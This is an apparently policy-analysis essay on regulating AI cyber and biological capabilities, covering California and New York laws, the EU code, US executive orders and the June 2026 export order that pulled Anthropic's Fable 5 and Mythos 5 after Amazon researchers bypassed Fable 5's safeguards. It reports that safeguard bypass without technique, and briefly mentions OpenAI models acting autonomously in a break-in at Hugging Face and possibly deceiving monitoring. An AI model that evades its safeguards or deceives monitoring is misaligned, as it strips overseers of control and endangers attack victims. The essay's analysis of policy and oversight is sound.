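Some machines are almost as hard to protect as human bodies. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI and Global Security*, says power plants and water systems often go years without updates because their parts have to keep working together and one failure could cause others. He considers this vulnerability "very difficult to change" and thinks models such as Mythos make it much easier for non-state groups to shut such systems down. His account makes the cyber danger sound closer to the biological one than Amodei's does.

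A head start of a few months helps little with those systems. An operator can still isolate a control system or keep manual controls as a backup, but both take money and time. Hendrycks' concern is therefore a reason to restrict the ability to attack industrial equipment for longer than the ability to attack browsers.

Cyberattacks on hospitals can harm patients as well as computers. If an attack closed 20 emergency departments for a week, each department normally saw 100 patients a day, and the delay killed one patient in 1,000, 14 people would die. A power failure lasting weeks across a whole region could kill many more. But a cyberattack would have to disable essential services very widely, and for a long time, to kill as many people as a severe epidemic.

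Biology also has defenses that people can build in advance. Amodei lists early detection, better protective equipment, vaccines against the most likely agents, and ways to clean indoor air, including a form of ultraviolet light. A vaccine made in advance works only against the diseases its makers expected, but clean air offers some protection against any airborne disease, including a new one. Mozilla's change to Firefox's templates worked similarly, blocking attacks that nobody had yet found.

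Partial protection can work surprisingly well against a disease that spreads from person to person. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round (3¹⁰). If cleaner air halves that rate, the tenth round has about 58 new cases (1.5¹⁰). Amodei expects such defenses to be limited for now, though he accepts that technology could shift the balance toward defense. Owners would have to install air-cleaning equipment building by building, which could take as long as replacing a hospital's old scanners.

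### Which restriction each field supports

In cybersecurity, the comparison supports tiered access, because many defenders need the restricted skill. Tiered access should last for months, until attackers can download an equally good model. The main exception is equipment that nobody can update.

In biology, the argument supports giving access to fewer users and keeping the restriction in place longer than in cybersecurity. Fewer defenders need the dangerous skills, and institutions can apply for access on behalf of their researchers. The restriction would have to last until society had better defenses, such as cleaner air, faster vaccine production and compulsory screening of DNA orders. That could take years, so developers should keep reducing how often they mistakenly block medical research.

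Under the inequality, a biological restriction could remain worthwhile after a rival publishes a similar model. With the values in the opening example, a cyber restriction stops being worthwhile if a rival's release lowers the share of harm it prevents to 20 percent. For biology, suppose *A* is 1,000 instead of 100, *D* is still 20, and *C* is 100 instead of 5 because of the loss to medicine. Preventing 20 percent of the harm is then worth 200, more than the 120 lost through the restriction. But if attacks are so unlikely that *A* is 100, the restriction isn't worthwhile even if it prevents all the harm. The case for a long restriction in biology therefore depends heavily on the probability of an attack, which nobody has measured well.

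A developer can't maintain such a restriction for years by itself, because open-weight models also improve at biology. Competitors also have a financial reason to leave out safeguards. Amodei reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. He is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but thinks biological weapons may be one narrow area where governments could agree, since even dictatorships don't want large-scale bioterrorism. Governments would find it harder to agree to limit hacking skill, because they use it to spy on each other.

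A developer that hosts a model can apply different rules to cybersecurity and biology, but anyone who downloads published weights gets the model's biological knowledge along with its hacking skill. A company might reasonably decide that the cyber risk of a new model no longer justifies keeping its weights private, and still have to keep them private because of what the model can do in biology.

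## Cyberattack harms in AI laws and reviews of open-weight models

Lawmakers usually cover biological weapons and cyberattacks in the same AI laws, but they do not always treat them alike. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March 2026 to resemble SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act.

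| Instrument | Cyber harm it names | Threshold | Main duty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, from one attack or a series | Test the model, add safeguards, be able to shut it down | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | Attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Not directly |
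| RAISE Act, as amended | Closely follows SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Not directly |
| EU Code of Practice | Help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks | No number | Assess and reduce the risk before release | Yes, for companies that sign |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have restricted releases the most. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill did not set a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. A court would have considered, among other things, whether the developer's precautions were worse than those for similar models.

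The tests also had to cover changes that other people might make to the model, including removing its safeguards. A developer offering a model as a service could point to its classifiers and its power to ban users, but one publishing the weights could not, so the same model might have been legal to sell as a service and illegal to publish. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

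The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mainly a transparency law. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it responds if so. The state can penalize a company for releasing a model that its framework rules out releasing. But the company writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

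SB 53 covers a model that gives a person expert-level assistance with biological weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal has a model write a destructive program and then releases the program himself, the damage could exceed $1 billion and still fall outside the law's definition. The definition therefore omits the danger that worried Carlini and colleagues in April, that people would use the model to write exploits.

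The 2025 espionage campaign would probably fall outside it too, because people made the key decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face fits better, since OpenAI's models acted on their own, but the damage was far below the threshold. OpenAI would probably have had to report that incident under SB 53 only if someone had been hurt, or if the models had deceived the company's monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

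The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's, with a few important differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Fines for repeat violations are also higher, at up to $3 million, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's financial regulator also gets broad authority to write further rules. That authority may matter more in the long run, since the regulator could use it to add detail on cyber risk without a new law.

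### The EU's code

The EU code comes closest to describing the harm that the cybersecurity dispute is about. It covers models that make attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging, for example by automatically finding flaws and writing exploits. It applies even when a person directs the attack, and it sets no minimum loss. Companies that sign the code agree to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves.

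Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights have already been published, an order to withdraw it would remove only the official copy.

The code also gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The legal basis for these reports is not entirely clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models that someone has set up for a particular use, and not for the models themselves. If a criminal builds an attack program around downloaded weights, the developer might never hear of the attack, or could dispute whether the resulting damage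 is an incident involving its model.

### The 2024 review of open-weight models

The US government studied open weights before it had much evidence about their use in cyberattacks. President Joe Biden ordered a review in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which listed automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws among the dangers of powerful models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, published the review in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

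NTIA used a marginal-risk test. It asked what risks and benefits open weights add to those of closed models and other existing technology. On cybersecurity, it noted that open-weight models could make attacks easier but could also help defenders. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It therefore advised the government to monitor the risks, decide in advance what evidence would justify a change of policy, and be ready to act if that evidence emerged.

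President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the review is now mainly of historical interest. Its test is still useful, and it produces different results for different models when applied to evidence from late 2026.

| Weights a company might publish | What attackers can already download | Added cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model as capable as GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | Small |
| A model as capable as Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well on AISI's ranges | Probably small since November |
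| A model as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Nothing known to be comparable | Potentially large |

In 2024, open models gave little more reason to worry than closed ones, because neither kind could do much without a skilled attacker. The difference in control matters more now, because the public can use GPT-6 Astra only with safeguards and monitoring, while an equally capable open model could be run without either. The evidence therefore supports restricting the first open release at a new level of capability, but not open weights as a class. Open weights also have the benefits NTIA wanted to count, though Hugging Face got them from a model well behind the frontier.

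Events in 2026 have exposed a weakness in the test. Each foreign release lowers the added risk of the next American one, so weights that would have failed in April could pass in November without becoming any safer. Both California bills exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere, but SB 53 doesn't count other large general-purpose AI models as an alternative source. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that GLM-5.3 gives the same ones. SB 1047 ruled out only models large enough for the bill to cover, so a developer could have pointed to a cheaper model instead.

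Monitoring also helps only if someone can act in time. CAISI has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which is roughly what NTIA recommended. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing it. Even if CAISI had finished a thorough test in that time, the US government had no authority to make a Chinese company delay the release.

### The June 2 executive order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." This designation depends on cyber capability and doesn't require prior harm, so the order doesn't have to set a threshold for deaths or financial losses.

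Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in the same period. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. The order says none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. It doesn't mention open weights, though "publication" and "distribution" seem to include them. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical order with a 90-day period, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

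In the earlier example with 1,000 flaws, a month of exclusive access lets fast defenders remove 39 percent of the exposure and slow ones 5 percent. During the government's 30 days of access, though, companies that repair software, such as Mozilla and Microsoft, would not necessarily have the model. They would benefit only if the government used it to look for flaws and reported them, perhaps through the clearinghouse that the same order created. The NSA might instead want to use some of the flaws. The order calls for conditions on how the government uses a model, but the public can't see them.

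The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, an official told reporters, but the White House didn't publish it. The Next Web reported that the framework was unclassified, although the benchmark and the threshold were classified. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and more than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House on August 4. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

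Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret makes sense because models could otherwise learn them in training, as GPT-6 Astra may have done with a public exploit test. It's harder to see why the threshold has to be secret, since telling a hospital that a model had crossed it wouldn't reveal how to attack anyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the models first.

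Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported on August 5, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework leaves out open models. 高 (2026) adds, in the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, that presidential advisers told the companies they would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now.

The exemption is odd if the purpose is to prevent misuse, because a test before release is most valuable when nobody can undo the release. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that the government accepted Fable 5 only after long negotiations over its classifiers, a kind of protection that users can remove from open weights. For now the exemption may make little difference, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test. It would matter if an American company were about to publish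 weights as capable as Astra's.

Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing that no law authorizes. The center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June.

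The two groups have a strong case about what happened in June and July, when the government decided in practice who could use two companies' models. Their case about the framework itself is weaker, since hardly anyone has read it. The order doesn't penalize companies for staying out, but lawyers at the firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) that companies that refuse may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

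### Anthropic's draft bill

Congress could replace these informal requests with a law. In August, Anthropic favored requiring tests and giving the government power to block dangerous models, as 高 reported. Anthropic also opposed overriding state safety laws unless Congress passed an equally strong law.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

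Going to court would address the complaint that the administration acts in secret and without clear authority. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet for cyber risk. GLM-5.3's weights became public in late August, and the wave of attacks came in October. Investigators still can't say how much GLM-5.3 contributed to the attacks. A government lawyer trying to block a comparable release in August would have had to prove, before there were any victims, that a catastrophe was about to happen.

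### One catastrophe or many small attacks

The attacks of autumn 2026 spread damage across hundreds of organizations, but most of the state laws' thresholds fit a different kind of event, such as a blackout that kills dozens of people. The table applies the two California definitions to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Critical harm under SB 1047? | Catastrophe under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone disables a power grid and causes $2 billion in property damage | Yes | Yes |
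| A person does the same with a model's precise instructions | Yes | No, because a person is in charge |
| A model acting alone steals $1 million from each of 5,000 small companies | Possibly, as crimes by a model with limited oversight | No, unless a court treats the thefts as one incident |
| People use a model to steal $1 million from each of 5,000 small companies | Probably not, since small companies are rarely critical infrastructure | No |

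The last case resembles ordinary cybercrime and costs $5 billion, more than the first. SB 1047 counted a "series of cyberattacks" together, but only if they were attacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which a court might or might not have interpreted to include thousands of thefts.

It can be hard to decide whether the damage from even a single malicious program counts as one incident or many. WannaCry locked more than 200,000 machines in 2017. At an assumed $5,000 in damage per machine, the total is more than $1 billion, but if each victim counts as a separate incident, each falls far below the threshold. SB 53 also counts only death, serious injury and property loss, and a hospital that cancels 3,000 operations because of an attack may suffer little property damage.

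Adding up all the losses over a year would solve this problem, but then a popular coding model might cross a $500 million threshold even if it helped defenders more than attackers. The FBI received reports of about $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, so a 4 percent increase would be enough. Somebody would also have to show which model caused which losses, and investigators often can't. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to that model. This is practical for a company with records of its users, but much less so for a developer whose weights people have downloaded.

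Lawmakers have at least two alternatives to putting a dollar figure on the disruption an attack causes. They could describe the disruption, as a bill before the Louisiana Legislature does by including attacks that seriously disrupt essential services such as water and healthcare. The bill also covers models that "materially facilitate" an attack, but still only if they do so without meaningful human oversight. Lawmakers could instead measure what a model can do, as the NSA's benchmark and the EU code do. A capability threshold works before anyone is hurt and covers small attacks as well as large ones. But like OpenAI's Critical rating, it doesn't measure marginal risk, so a regulator would also need to compare the model with the available open-weight ones.

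### Weights already released abroad

Most duties in these laws fall on developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the copies they controlled, but not of copies that other people had downloaded.

Some of the laws formally apply to foreign companies. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the AI Act covers anyone who supplies a model in the EU. A Chinese developer with customers in either place has some reason to comply, but one that only posts files on a public website may have no local office to inspect or revenue to fine.

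A capable foreign model may also have been trained with too little computation for the laws to cover. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would then take about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7 percent of the threshold in the California bills. That is also below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although the Commission can designate smaller models. Efficient training makes a model cheaper for attackers to run and can also exempt its developer. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

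The remaining option is to regulate users of foreign weights. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They warn that removing the models later would take years.

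The chairs' argument is about supply-chain security. They warn that a company running the model might come to depend on a rival country or on software with hidden faults. This has little to do with criminals who use the same model to attack others, and a ban that applies to federal contractors would not affect those criminals. Like Saxe, the chairs want the United States to build up its own open models, which attackers could also download.

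The House proposal could also make defense harder. A federal contractor in Hugging Face's position, facing a live intrusion while closed models refused to analyze the evidence, could not use GLM-5.2. It would need to have arranged vetted access to a closed model, or have a capable enough American open-weight model, before the attack began.

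## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used existing export control powers to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Those powers had previously affected AI mainly by limiting sales of advanced chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) as the first known use of the powers against a particular frontier model.

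### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models.

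At 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but the company did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

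Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available. Lutnick seems to have intended a full shutdown. According to a Wall Street Journal account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, when Amodei told Lutnick that Anthropic could no longer keep the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Britain reportedly asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, but the United States refused.

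On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

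Fable 5 was safe to sell only if the safeguards separating it from Mythos 5 held. David Sacks said the bypass of these safeguards was serious because it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." In his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government acted "reluctantly." Sacks thought the refusal was inconsistent with Anthropic's position on Mythos, and he had a point, since the company had spent two months publicly warning how dangerous a model of this class could be in the wrong hands.

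Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities it revealed as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce Fable 5's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research.

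Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with fixing the bypass. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). This is a version of the head-start argument in which the government is the defender that gets the head start. In the earlier example with 1,000 flaws, an 18-day head start removes 26 percent of the exposure for fast defenders but only 3 percent for slow ones, and government systems are often slow to update. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the companies that were using it to repair software, which could have continued if the order had covered only Fable 5.

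Access to Mythos had caused friction between Anthropic and the government before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, but the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before June 9. The bypass may therefore have triggered the order without being its main cause.

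Some critics suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests a wider worry about capable models, although the order to Anthropic, unlike the request, was backed by criminal penalties.

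### What the bypass added

If Anthropic's results are right, the reported bypass added almost no risk. In the inequality *pA* > *D* + *C*, *A* would then be close to zero, so even a perfectly effective restriction would do more harm than it prevented.

However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the bypass might also have worked on harder tasks than those demonstrated. Testers could check this by trying the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test. When the order ended, neither Amazon's report nor any technical assessment by the government was public.

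This uncertainty could justify a short pause. Suppose Fable 5 would do 100 units of harm a day if the bypass opened up all of Mythos 5's abilities, and no extra harm if it didn't, while each day offline harms users by 5 units. At a 10 percent chance that the bypass is that broad, the expected harm of keeping the model online is 10 units a day, so it should be taken offline. If tests lower the chance to 1 percent, the expected harm falls to 1 unit a day, and the model should be restored. Mowshowitz thought the government's technical case was nonsense, but he still believed Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 offline while it argued, because refusing the White House was politically unwise.

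Security executives and researchers objected to the order within two days. Alex Stamos led an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, arguing that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories on Sunday evening, including Moussouris and the head of the security company Sophos. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported more than 80 the next day.

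According to SecurityWeek, the signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks." That fits Anthropic's findings about the bypass but understates the models' abilities. Mythos 5 had succeeded more than twice as often as Opus 4.8 on Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and Anthropic says no other model is as effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The signatories' argument about the harm to defenders was stronger, since many signatories use such models in their work.

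They also warned that Chinese models were only months behind, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 soon provided an example. According to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), subscribers got the model on June 13, the day after the order, and Z.ai published the weights on June 16. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* gives the same date for the weights. For the next two weeks, an American hospital could not use Fable 5 even with its safeguards on, while a foreign attacker could download a capable model that refused very little.

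The timing shows how little one country's order can do about another country's models. But GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so if the bypass had given the public everything Mythos 5 could do, blocking it would still have kept a valuable capability from attackers. Kimi K2.7 is better evidence against the order, because Anthropic found that the model could reproduce the results that had alarmed the government.

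### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day, wrongly blocking an extra 0.5 percent would stop 50,000 of them.

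Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it. The change probably did little to stop attackers, at least for the tasks in Amazon's report, so its main benefit may have been restoring access to the model.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Lutnick's three conditions for lifting the controls. Anthropic had to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic went further and promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing power and staff for joint research, and prompt notice of significant bypasses.

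The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the specific terms of these commitments were still undisclosed in mid-July. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define either condition. Anthropic's customers therefore could not tell what might shut the model down again.

### Anthropic's criteria for judging a bypass

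Anthropic argued that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, which left governments without a standard for when to act. It proposed four criteria and began drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The last column shows how the criteria apply to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
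| Capability gain | The user can do things that existing tools, including weaker models, can't | Low, by Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the result into an attack takes little skill or effort | Not scored publicly |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to find | Not scored publicly |

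The first criterion is the marginal-risk test in another form, and Anthropic did not explain how to combine it with the others. A simple average could rank a harmless bypass above a dangerous one. Suppose each criterion has a score from 1 to 10. A well-known, easy and broad bypass that gives attackers nothing new would score 1, 10, 10 and 10, for an average of 7.75. A bypass that gives them a devastating new ability but is narrow, difficult and secret might score 10, 2, 2 and 2, for an average of 4. It would make more sense to measure the capability gain first and use the other three scores to decide how quickly to respond.

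The scores also depend on who assigns them. A developer has a financial reason to rate a bypass in its own product as minor, and a competitor may have one to rate it as serious. A government could use the same criteria, but developers could rely on them only if it published the score at which it would act.

### The legal tool

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can privately tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never this broadly.

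The rule Lutnick cited lets the Commerce Department require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia, will use the item. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the public record gave some factual basis for that fear. But the order covered every foreign person anywhere, including a Canadian accountant or a foreign engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco. Lutnick also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technology.

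It is also doubtful that using a model online counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only the answer crosses the border, and the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

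Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model gradually transfers its technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules already exempt compiled code that a company shares with foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer the source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) takes the government's authority more seriously and calls the legal framework "facially plausible." He thinks export law fits the model weights best, but a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. The government could also argue that answers useful for cyberattacks are controlled technology. But to justify blocking every answer, it would have to show that the safeguards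 could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm represented Legion, so it is not a neutral critic of the order. Anthropic complied instead of challenging the order in court, and another company facing criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline would probably do the same.

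### Evidence, notice, appeal and who decides

On June 12 Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and the letter had no details of the security concern. The developer has to fix the bypass and should be given it, though officials may have good reason not to publish it. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models, including open-weight ones, by the same standard. An official had told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set. That comparison covers the models' full abilities, but the bypass had shown only a small part of Fable 5's.

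Customers had no warning, and the two sides disagree about how much Anthropic had. Officials say they spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the first demand came at 1 p.m. with no details of the threat.

A company has few ways to appeal. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the usual public comment requirements and the ordinary route to judicial review. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion did, but such a case can easily take longer than the 18 days the order lasted. An emergency order that a federal court issues without hearing the other side generally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. Congress could put a similar limit on emergency orders against AI models, so that the government could act within hours but would soon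 have to defend its evidence before a judge.

It was also unclear who was in charge. Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, the NSA had been pressing for controls, and Lutnick signed the letter. The House members had to ask who could restore access. Anthropic does not dispute that the government should have this power, but wants Congress to create it through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." CAISI has the expertise to supply those facts, but it is part of the department that issued the order, so a company might reasonably want a second opinion from testers independent of both the company and the government.
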